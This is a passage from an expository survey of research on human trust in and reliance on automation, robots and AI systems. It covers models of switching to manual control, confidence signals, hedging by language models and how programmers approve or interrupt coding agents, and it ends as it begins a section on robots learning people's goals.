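A person who rates their trust in a robot at 0.6 may let it carry a wine glass if their own hands shake, but may refuse if they work as a waiter. In 1994 Lee and Moray compared operators' trust in the automatic controls of the simulated pasteurisation plant with their self-confidence in running it by hand. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) recounts that operators tended to use full automatic control when their trust was greater than their self-confidence, and full manual control when it was less. They seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. Their choice also depended on which kind of control they had been using, so two operators with the same trust and self-confidence might run the plant differently.

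### Why people are slow to switch

Gao and Lee explain this with decision field theory, in which a person's preference drifts as they consider the possible outcomes, and they act once it crosses a threshold. The original theory covers single decisions, and Gao and Lee extended it to a series in which each decision affects what the person learns before the next.

At each step, the operator first updates a belief B about how capable the automation is:

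B′ = B + (C − B) / b₁ when the operator can see how the automation performs

B′ = B + (B₀ − B) / b₀ when the operator cannot

C is the automation's true capability and B₀ is the operator's initial belief. An interface that shows capability perfectly has b₁ = 1, and a less clear one has a higher value. The larger b₀ is, the more slowly the belief drifts back to its starting point when the operator has nothing to go on. Trust then follows the belief with a lag:

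T′ = (1 − s) · T + s · B′ + noise

Self-confidence S follows the same equations, with the operator's own capability in place of the automation's. The preference for automation is the difference between the two:

P = T − S

An operator using the automation takes over when P falls below −θ, and one in manual control goes back to the automation when P rises above θ. Between those values, the operator stays in the current mode.

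Gao and Lee set s to 0.5 and θ to 0.27, and used b₁ = 2 for a fairly clear interface. Suppose the automation's capability is normally 1 but drops to 0.2 during a fault that lasts five steps. Suppose also that the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6, there is no noise, and the operator can see how the automation is doing even when it is not in control.

| Step | Capability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | In control |
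|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.40 | automation |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | +0.20 | automation |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.15 | automation |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.31 | operator |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.45 | −0.15 | operator |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.77 | +0.17 | operator |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.92 | +0.32 | automation |

The operator takes over on the fifth bad step and hands control back on the fifth good one. Trust is 0.45 at both step 3 and step 6, but the automation is in control at step 3 and the operator at step 6. To predict who is in control, a designer would need to know who was in control a moment earlier, even if they knew the operator's trust and self-confidence exactly.

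Recovery is much slower if the operator can judge the automation only while using it. With Gao and Lee's b₀ of 50, each step then closes only a fiftieth of the gap between the belief and its initial value. If the initial value was 1, the operator goes back to the automation after about 90 steps. If it was 0.8, P levels off at 0.2 and the operator never goes back. In the full model, noise would bring some people back sooner. Based on a simulation, Gao and Lee suggest that this difference in what operators can observe may explain why trust in an automatic pump failed to recover fully in one earlier study, while people in other studies returned to automation promptly after failures. An experiment could test the idea by showing some operators how the idle automation would be performing and hiding it from others.

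Gao and Lee checked the model against data from 24 people who ran the plant for 38 four-minute trials, some with faults in the automatic controls and some with faults in the manual ones. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how much people used the automation. Gao and Lee fitted some of the model's parameters to the same data, so these percentages don't show how well it would predict the behaviour of new operators.

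Their search does show which parts of the model matter. In one condition, removing the threshold lowered the fit from 79 to 6 per cent, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth within a trial. Setting s to 1, so that trust followed belief without a lag, lowered it only to 77 per cent. These data are good evidence that people stick with the kind of control they are using, but weak evidence that they do so because trust is slow to change.

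People also learn about their own skill by taking over. Operators' self-confidence rose markedly when they ran the plant by hand during automation faults. An operator who never takes over doesn't get this evidence, and may keep relying on a mediocre machine because they underrate their own ability.

### Adding risk and workload

Reliance also depends on perceived risk and workload, and Parasuraman and Riley warned that large individual differences make it hard to predict. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, combine trust, risk and workload in a model that they fit to one driver at a time:

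T′ = a_T · T + b_T · d + c_T

R′ = a_R · R + b_R · d + c_R

W′ = a_W · W + b_W · d + c_W

T is trust, R is the driver's perceived risk of an accident and W is workload, all from 0 to 1. The road conditions enter through d, which is 1 on a demanding stretch and 0 elsewhere. Each a is the share of a quantity that carries over from one second to the next, each b is the effect of a demanding road, and each c is a constant. The model is a hybrid because these three quantities change smoothly while reliance is either on or off. The driver uses the automation if

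T > θ_T or R < θ_R or W > θ_W

One condition is enough. The driver takes over only when trust is low, risk seems high and the workload is manageable.

The following values are invented, but their signs match the averages in the study.

| | a | b | c | Uses the automation if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.98 | −0.006 | 0.014 | above 0.6 |
| Perceived risk | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.010 | below 0.3 |
| Workload | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.015 | above 0.8 |

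Suppose this driver enters a construction zone at 0 seconds and leaves it at 60.

| Seconds | Trust | Perceived risk | Workload | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | on |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.38 | on |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 | off |
| 60 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 | off |
| 90 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.34 | on |

Perceived risk passes its threshold after 6 seconds, but the driver trusts the automation enough to leave it on until 21 seconds. At 87 seconds the driver switches it on again because the risk seems low, although trust (0.58) is slightly lower than when they took over (0.60). High workload can also make the driver return control to the automation. If the workload threshold were 0.45, the driver would take over at 21 seconds and hand control back at 28, in the middle of the construction zone, because driving through it had become too much work.

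Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people in a driving simulator, who could switch the automation on and off as they passed through several construction zones. The automation never made a mistake, though the researchers didn't tell drivers this. Drivers rated their trust, risk and workload when the simulation paused at junctions. For 13 of them, the model was right more than 80 per cent of the time about whether the automation was on. Trust alone explained the switches in six of the fitted models, perceived risk alone in three, and both together in two. Workload was a factor in only one, perhaps because drivers had nothing to do besides supervise the car.

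The accuracy figures make the model look better than it is. In four cases, it never predicted that the driver would switch the automation on or off. In two of those cases it was right 100 per cent of the time, which means that the drivers never switched either, and in a third it was right 90 per cent of the time. A fair test would compare the model with the guess that a driver will carry on as before, but Jeevanandam and Jain don't report one.

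Those figures also come from models fitted to all of the driving they describe. For seven drivers whose models fitted well, the researchers refitted the model to the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time for four drivers, and between 36 and 67 per cent of the time for the other three. For one driver it predicted all three takeovers. But both halves came from the same drive, so nobody has yet tested the model on a new drive or with automation that fails. It would need changes to handle failures, because its equations leave out the automation's performance. Trust in the model also changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off, so the model can't reproduce how slowly an operator's trust recovers once they have stopped using the machine.

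### Watching as a middle course

A driver who leaves the automation on but keeps watching the road relies on it to steer, but not to steer safely. Looking away is a further form of reliance, which isn't captured by a model that includes only whether the automation is on or off.

The wine glass shows when watching makes sense. Success is still worth 3 and a breakage −9. Suppose that a person who watches closely catches half of the robot's slips, for a score of 0, and that watching costs 0.3 in effort. If the person's belief in success is b, the options are worth

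leave it and look away: 12b − 9

leave it and watch: 7.5b − 4.8

take over: 0

The person should take over if b is below 0.64, watch if it is between 0.64 and 0.93, and look away if it is above 0.93. Without the option of watching, they would need b to be at least 0.75 to leave the glass to the robot. Someone who can step in at the last moment can therefore reasonably use a machine they would otherwise refuse.

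Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured both forms of reliance. Forty participants could watch online videos while a simulated car drove along a motorway. They rated their trust eight times in each drive, which lasted about 15 minutes. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, the experimenters added heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves, and told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

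| Average | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were large and statistically significant, but their cause is less clear. A swerve is evidence of the car's ability, so people may have become more careful because they thought a mistake was more likely, rather than because they thought its consequences would be worse. All participants also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues point out that trust usually grows with use, which would have made the differences smaller, but they could not separate the effect of the weather from that of the swerves.

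In a third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time, early in the drive for half the participants and late for the others. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, not a significant difference. The researchers followed recovery in the 20 people who had the early failures. Their trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure, and it fully recovered over the next two ratings. These participants watched the road more during the failures and then went back to the video, with no sign that the extra watching lasted longer than needed.

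Trust and monitoring may be less closely linked in daily work. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced British railway signallers who supervised a system that sets routes for trains. Signallers could override a single decision without switching the system off, and only one chose not to use it. On average they spent 48 per cent of their time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea.

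Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the system and a better understanding of how it worked than those who intervened most. Balfe and colleagues found no such difference between those who monitored most and least. They suggest this is partly because signallers with someone to talk to spent less time watching. But each group had only five to eight people, so the comparisons could easily have missed a real link between trust and monitoring. Interventions also varied for other reasons. One signaller was observed on two trouble-free days at the same workstation and intervened far more on one than on the other.

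### Ability and intention

The models described so far leave out the machine's intentions, which Muir distinguished from its competence. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, separated the two in an online game with 400 people. In each round, a drone could go to one of two places. Participants either let it choose or gave up 3 points to choose for it.

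Participants first played five rounds of searching for targets and saw the results. The drones differed in how often they succeeded and in whether they preferred risky places with more targets or safer ones. Participants then decided whether to delegate to the drone in two new tasks, without seeing the results. Mapping required the same ability as searching but a different kind of choice, while fire-fighting required a new ability but a similar choice between risk and safety. Participants' estimates of the drone's ability carried over better to mapping, and their estimates of its attitude to risk carried over better to fire-fighting.

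Half the participants believed that they were working with a robot. For these 200, Xie and colleagues fitted the log-odds of delegating (the logarithm of the chance of delegating divided by the chance of not doing so):

1.36 + 0.94K − 1.80I − 2.35M + 3.99(M · I) + 2.46U

K is how capable the person thinks the drone is and I is how strongly they think it prefers risk, both from 0 to 1. M is 1 if the person would choose the riskier place themselves and 0 otherwise. (In the mapping task, it records a preference for accuracy instead.) U is the part of the person's trust rating that K and I do not explain. For a typical participant with K at 0.5 and U at 0, the formula gives these chances of delegating:

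| | Drone seems cautious (I = 0.2) | Drone seems bold (I = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers the safer place | 81% | 60% |
| Person prefers the riskier place | 48% | 77% |

People delegated more when the drone seemed to share their preference, and its ability had a smaller effect. For a cautious person with a cautious drone, raising the drone's ability, K, from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of delegating only from 77 to 85 per cent. The effect may be small because participants who took over in this game changed the drone's destination but still had to use the same drone. A weak drone therefore gave them little reason to take over, whereas a surgeon who takes over from a weak robot both changes the plan and carries it out.

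A model with overall trust as its only predictor fitted the decisions clearly worse than the full formula. Participants who thought their partner was another person showed the same gap between trust and reliance. They reported more trust than the robot group but did not delegate significantly more often, and both groups played with the same software. However, participants gave their ratings after each decision, and in the search rounds after seeing the result, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the drone to fit what they had just done.

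### How people supervise AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents now face these choices many times a day. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The user can have it ask for permission before each action, or let it act without asking and interrupt if something looks wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents. The Decoder reports that new users approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 to about 9 per cent of the agent's work steps, which suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance and so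 rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users resemble the person who leaves the glass to the robot and watches.

However, the figures record clicks, not where people were looking. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Growing trust is one explanation for the rise in automatic approval, but Anthropic cautions (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to suit them as they learned the product. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving more satisfied users in the experienced group.

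According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to run an individual action but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. People may examine plans more closely because plans show what the agent intends, which Xie and colleagues' participants also cared about. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

Researchers can learn very little about calibration from an approval rate. Suppose that one command in 500 is harmful. Someone who reads every request and rejects only the harmful ones approves 99.8 per cent, and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100 per cent. The rates are so close that, to tell these two people apart, researchers need to know which commands were harmful.

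Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one of the requests for their approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is direct evidence that people approve things they should refuse, and do so more often as they receive more requests.

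The result may overstate the problem in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose and less reason to read each request. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in people's real projects, with their consent, would give a better estimate of how often they miss one.

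Even that would measure reliance, not trust. A programmer who correctly expects one command in 500 to be harmful may still approve them all to save time. Their trust is well calibrated, so telling them how reliable the agent is would not make them read more carefully. Another programmer may approve everything because they think the agent never makes mistakes, and the same information could change their behavior a great deal. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking people, before they decide, how likely the next command is to do harm.

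## What happens when a robot shows that it is unsure

A programmer who has to approve hundreds of commands could save time by reading only the ones the agent marks as doubtful. Confidence signals could also help pilots, drivers and factory workers by drawing their attention to the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong. But the signals make decisions more accurate only if people do better than the machine in those cases.

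Suppose a machine labels half of its advice "high confidence" and the other half "low confidence". The high-confidence advice is right 90 per cent of the time, and the low-confidence advice 60 per cent. A person can follow all the advice, or follow only the high-confidence advice and use their own judgement for the rest.

| Person's own accuracy on low-confidence cases | Follows all the advice | Follows only high-confidence advice |
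|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 80% |

In general, ignoring low-confidence advice changes overall accuracy by

share of low-confidence cases × (person's accuracy on them − machine's accuracy on them)

When a robot is unsure, the person may also be much less accurate than usual, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which this happened. Seeing the machine's confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

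### Spotting errors and refusing advice

A warning can make people better at telling good advice from bad, or it can simply make them refuse more of both. Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory. It measures discrimination as

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A separate measure, bias, captures how inclined the person is to agree overall.

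Suppose the advice is right 75 per cent of the time and there are only two options, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right choice.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | 85% |
| Warning makes the person more reluctant | 80% | 17% | 1.8 | 81% |
| Warning helps the person spot errors | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 90% |

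The reluctant person accepts much less wrong advice but makes more mistakes overall, because most of the advice they now refuse is right. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong hasn't changed. Researchers who counted only how often people accepted wrong advice would conclude that the reluctance had helped.

### Why confidence information helped pilots more than students

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied pilots who used an automated aid to detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. Others saw a continually updated display of its confidence, and they were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice. Many of them reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

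*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no such overall benefit. In the study, 131 undergraduates chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. For each choice, they had 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and to allow for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. 67 of the participants also saw each suggestion labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told them, accurately, that these labels meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance that the suggestion was right.

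| | Highly confident | Somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| Right decisions | 88% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the advice itself | 90% | 60% |

Participants rejected more of the advice labelled "somewhat confident", took longer over it and found those missions more work. But they were about equally good at telling good advice from bad under both labels, and participants who saw labels made the right decision about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for those who didn't.

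The two studies differ most in how accurate the low-confidence advice was. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the pilots' aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 per cent when it was low. If the pilots were choosing between two actions, rejecting all the low-confidence advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the vehicle task. Always rejecting such advice was therefore a fairly good rule for the pilots, even though they lost some good advice, but it would have been a bad rule for the students.

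The students also had little to gain from the labels because they were already good at the task. In practice missions without the Recommender, they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. If they had followed all the "highly confident" advice and made their other choices as well as they did in practice, they would have been right 86.5 per cent of the time, about two points more than people managed without labels. They missed part of that gain because they rejected some of the "highly confident" advice, which was right 90 per cent of the time.

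Time pressure may matter too. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a likely one, have helped people in experiments where they also had a second task. People who don't have time to check every case gain more from knowing which ones to check.

Desai and colleagues, in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), gave operators of moving robots live feedback on the robot's confidence. The feedback changed how operators divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust in it, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect. Kaniarasu and colleagues, in *Robot Confidence and Trust Alignment* (2013), also gave operators live confidence feedback, and developed measures of how closely trust follows the robot's performance from moment to moment.

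### Showing the reasons as well

Every participant in the vehicle experiment also worked with two levels of transparency, meaning how much the machine shows of its reasons, plans and expected results. At the lower level, the Recommender showed only how much weight it gave to time, fuel and discovery. At the higher level, it also showed which vehicle it rated better on each, how it had calculated the scores and which conditions it had included. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

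With the fuller display, participants accepted 91 per cent of the correct advice, up from about 86 per cent. They also decided about a second faster and found the work easier. The share of correct decisions rose from 82.5 to 86.5 per cent.

The improvement came from participants doubting good advice less. They rejected 73 per cent of the wrong advice with the fuller display and 72 per cent without it, although the display often contained the evidence of the mistake. They also became more inclined to agree overall. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that people may not examine such a display closely enough to catch errors, and cite an earlier experiment in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. They found no sign that combining the fuller display with a "somewhat confident" label helped more than either alone, though they had expected the label to prompt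 people to study the display.

### Guidance that weakens as the machine becomes less sure

People who steer something together with a machine can feel its confidence through their hands. In Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, an operator and a robot arm together put a peg into a hole. The operator moved a handle at a separate workstation and watched the hole through a camera. The robot followed a fixed path to where it expected the hole to be. The arm's target position was a blend of the two:

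target = α · (machine's position) + (1 − α) · (operator's position)

The weight α is 1 minus the estimated probability that the machine fails. Owan and colleagues assumed that the machine's error in locating the hole followed a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 10 millimetres. At a distance d above the expected surface, this gives

α = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The machine therefore has nearly full control far from the surface and loses it on the way down, as a collision becomes more likely. A virtual spring also pulled the operator's handle towards the machine's path, with a stiffness in newtons per metre of

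k = 10 + 65α

| Peg's position relative to the expected surface | α | Stiffness (N/m) | Force needed to hold the handle 20 mm off the machine's path (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm above | 1.00 | 75 | 1.5 |
| 10 mm above | 0.84 | 65 | 1.3 |
| At the surface | 0.50 | 43 | 0.9 |
| 10 mm beyond | 0.16 | 20 | 0.4 |

The limits of 10 and 75 came from tests in which a practised user moved a cursor to a target with springs of fixed strength. The user was fastest with the stiff spring when it pulled towards the target, and with the weak spring when it pulled 30 millimetres to the side. A spring of constant strength would have to compromise between these cases.

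In the main experiment, the researchers moved the hole sideways by up to 30 millimetres. Working alone, the robot failed in most runs once the hole was more than 6 millimetres from the expected place. With the operator, it succeeded in all 70 runs, and the average time rose from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds.

These results show that adding a person who can see the hole helps, but they don't show that conveying the robot's confidence by force does. One practised operator did all the shared runs, which were compared only with runs by the robot alone. Researchers could test the effect of the force separately by keeping the same blend of control but holding the spring at a constant stiffness. The researchers in this study also supplied the typical size of the robot's error, as Cheng and colleagues did in their experiment.

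Unlike a label, force affects people whether or not they interpret it. The label "somewhat confident" doesn't help a student who ignores it, but an operator who has never heard of α still finds it easier to pull away from a weak spring. The drawback is that a robot that is confident but wrong pulls hard in the wrong direction.

### Hesitation as a signal

A robot arm can also show doubt by the way it moves. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* bases the design of such movements on how far the robot commits to moving towards its goal and how much of its motion it spends checking its surroundings. A confident robot commits fully and checks little, and a curious one commits but keeps checking. A hesitant robot alternates between advancing and withdrawing, and a fearful one withdraws while staying watchful.

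Fifty-five people watched animations of an arm approaching an object in these four ways. For each animation, they chose from "confident", "curious", "hesitant", "fearful", "none" and "other".

| Intended state | Main features of the movement | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach with one pause | 47 of 55 |
| Curious | Two pauses, with sideways looks of 20 degrees | 29 of 55 |
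| Hesitant | Slow approach with five pauses and three 5 cm retreats | 34 of 55 |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 of 55 |

People identified all four much more often than expected by chance, but 13 took the curious robot for a hesitant one, and 14 took the hesitant robot for a fearful one. These errors matter because a person might wait for a robot that is gathering information, help one that can't decide, and look for danger near one that seems afraid.

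The study also compared pairs of movements that differed in a single feature. Fifty-four people thought five retreats looked more hesitant than one, and one person thought the opposite. Longer pauses, longer retreats and a slower approach also made the arm look more hesitant. But longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach also made the fearful arm look more fearful. People can seemingly learn from these features how strongly a robot is holding back, but much less about why.

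People would probably recognise these movements less often in a workplace. The participants knew they were watching expressive behaviour, saw all four animations side by side and could choose from a list that included the right answers. Before they saw the list, they most often described the hesitant arm as "confused". Nobody had to decide whether to rely on the robot, so the study shows that people can read hesitation but not that doing so helps them step in at the right time.

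### Signals to pedestrians and passers-by

Pedestrians have only a few seconds to interpret a car's behaviour. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people crossed a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In two conditions, the car braked steadily and a screen on its front read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. In the other two conditions, the car had no such screen and signalled uncertainty by slowing, speeding up again and then stopping, more abruptly when its confidence was low. In all four, it stopped and projected a green crossing onto the road.

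People found the screen easier to notice and more intuitive than the uneven braking, and they felt safer and trusted the car more with the screen. They also rated safety and trust higher when the car's confidence was high. Seven people understood the uneven braking as uncertainty or hesitation, while others thought the car had a system error or had changed its mind. Four people mistook the percentage on the screen for the battery level.

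Part of the screen's advantage may come from the smoother driving that went with it. Even the car that displayed 20 per cent seemed more confident, on average, than the cars that braked unevenly. A fairer comparison would use the same braking with and without the screen. The study also had no car that was uncertain but did not signal its uncertainty, so it can't show that revealing uncertainty increases trust.

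The study also doesn't show that pedestrians made better decisions, because the car always stopped. It isn't clear how they should have responded to the numbers, either. If being hit is a thousand times as bad as crossing now is good, the break-even rule requires a pedestrian to be 99.9 per cent sure that the car will yield, so anyone who read the number as the chance of yielding should have waited at both 20 and 90 per cent. One participant said that even 95 per cent would feel insecure, but another would have crossed at 90, apparently treating the number more like a school mark than a probability. A signal that appears only when the car is committed to staying still might serve pedestrians better.

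Passers-by have less reason than pedestrians to pay attention to a robot's doubts. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers secretly controlled what looked like a delivery robot on a university campus and had it stop in front of a puddle full of leaves. A pair of eyepieces on the robot flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look saw a picture with the puddle highlighted, an explanation that the robot was unsure about it, and a request for help.

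Over 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people walked past, or roughly 450 for each time someone helped. Adding a waving flag and then a beep did not clearly increase the number who helped. Of 21 people who noticed the robot but moved on, nine hadn't realised it needed help. Another nine understood that it was in trouble, but some of them thought they shouldn't touch someone else's property or that the robot needed an expert.

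Those who helped usually told the robot that it was safe to go on, and many enjoyed helping. In interviews, ten said the encounter had increased their trust in the robot, six said it had made little difference, and one said it had reduced their trust. Some saw asking for help as a sign of intelligence, and others liked that the robot still needed people. But these people were curious enough to stop, and the delay didn't inconvenience them. A customer whose dinner is late might think less of a robot that can't get past a puddle.

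Yu and colleagues argue that people who approach a robot unprompted are more likely to complete the interaction. They contrast their low dropout rate with an earlier study in which a robot asked about 100 people for directions and only 36 completed the interaction. But their 29 cases are defined as ones in which somebody helped, so they provide little evidence about how many people dropped out. A robot may still get more help per hour by asking directly, though it would also bother more people.

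### When an AI assistant hedges

AI assistants usually express doubt in words. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." These phrases made people less confident in an assistant's answers and less likely to accept them, but did not make their decisions more accurate. d′ is designed to detect this general shift towards refusal.

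A September 2026 study by Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges work better when they appear in the right places. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person described pieces to the AI model GPT-4.1, which had to pick each one from 24 similar-looking pieces. The person could not see the model's picks. The model often just repeated the person's description, so a reply about "the pink piece" fitted several pieces equally well.

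The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who judged whether the model had picked the right piece and whether they would accept the move. Only 36 per cent of the moves were right. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What the person saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
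| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% |

(The last column counts accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one, and follows from the other figures.)

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the piece they had asked for. It sounded no less confident than the original, so people were responding to the message's content, not its tone.

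Hedges on about half of the wrong moves helped further, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to put these hedges, and a working assistant doesn't have those answers. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made it sound just as unsure but did not improve decisions. The fall from 56 to 54 per cent does not show that they did harm, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they told right moves from wrong.

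The hedges based on the model's uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69 per cent of them were justified. Hedging at random would have achieved about 64 per cent. With a hedge, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent for wrong moves and from 87 to 49 per cent for right ones. Someone judging all 42 moves would refuse about five more wrong moves and about five more right ones. Hedging might still be worthwhile if a wrong piece causes much more trouble than an unnecessary question.

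Hedging some moves may also affect how people interpret the others. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56 to 62 per cent, perhaps because people took the lack of a warning as reassurance. The researchers did not report a significance test for this rise, so the evidence for this effect is weak.

The participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences. In a live puzzle, they could have asked the model which piece it meant, and they would have learned from earlier mistakes how reliable its hedges were.

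### Whether the machine knows when it is wrong

A confidence signal can be inaccurate in two ways. It is poorly calibrated if the stated confidence doesn't match how often the machine is right, and it discriminates poorly if that confidence is about the same whether the machine is right or wrong. A model that is right 53 per cent of the time and reports 53 per cent confidence on every move is perfectly calibrated, but its signal doesn't help people decide which moves to check.

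Poelitz and colleagues measured both properties over 554 of GPT-4.1's moves. They scored discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct move had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the confidence estimate | Average confidence | Actual accuracy | Typical calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
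| Probabilities the model used to pick a piece | 97% | 53% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same probabilities after correction | 53% | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Probabilities the model gave when asked separately | 55% | 53% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Correcting the original probabilities removed most of their overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. On the moves used in the experiment with people, the separately requested probabilities had a discrimination of only 0.5, which helps explain why hedges based on the model's uncertainty helped so little.

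The researchers also varied the puzzle to see what affected the models' uncertainty. When they made the instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all made more mistakes and reported more uncertainty. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, the models made many more mistakes, but their uncertainty barely rose. The models were often almost as confident in a lookalike as they had been in the right piece. Their uncertainty was therefore a much better sign of an unclear request than of confusion between similar pieces. The models also rarely voiced their doubts, asking for clarification on between 3.5 and 16.7 per cent of turns.

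Mistakes of this kind are a problem for any confidence signal, because a machine's confidence doesn't account for what it has overlooked. Tatasciore and colleagues raise the same concern about their Recommender. They assigned its labels to match the true accuracy of its advice, but a real program that missed the rain might be highly confident as a result.

The two-label example shows how much an inaccurate signal can worsen decisions. Suppose a person has a 70 per cent chance of being right on every case and uses their own judgement whenever the label is low. The machine is still right 75 per cent of the time overall.

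| Labels | Machine's accuracy when the label is high | Machine's accuracy when the label is low | Person's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Random | 75% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Reversed | 60% | 90% | 65% |

Without labels, this person could follow all the advice and be right 75 per cent of the time, so even random labels do harm. Feedback can limit the damage, because people who see the results may learn to ignore a useless label. Poelitz and colleagues report a 2022 finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that a model's observed accuracy has more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accept its predictions. But a pedestrian who meets a car once, or a programmer whose agent makes one harmful mistake in 500 commands, gets very little feedback.

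## How people teach and correct a robot that is unsure of their goals

A label such as "somewhat confident" warns people that a machine may be wrong but doesn't reduce the machine's uncertainty. When a robot is unsure what a person wants, that person can resolve the uncertainty by showing the robot what to do, stopping it or answering a question. The robot can infer a person's goal from their actions, just as people infer a robot's goal from its path. A person who knows this may act partly to show the robot what they want.

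Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for this inference. The robot watches someone act and works out which reward function would explain their behaviour, usually by assuming they are doing the task as well as they can. A person who is teaching breaks that assumption. For example, the quickest way to make coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is.

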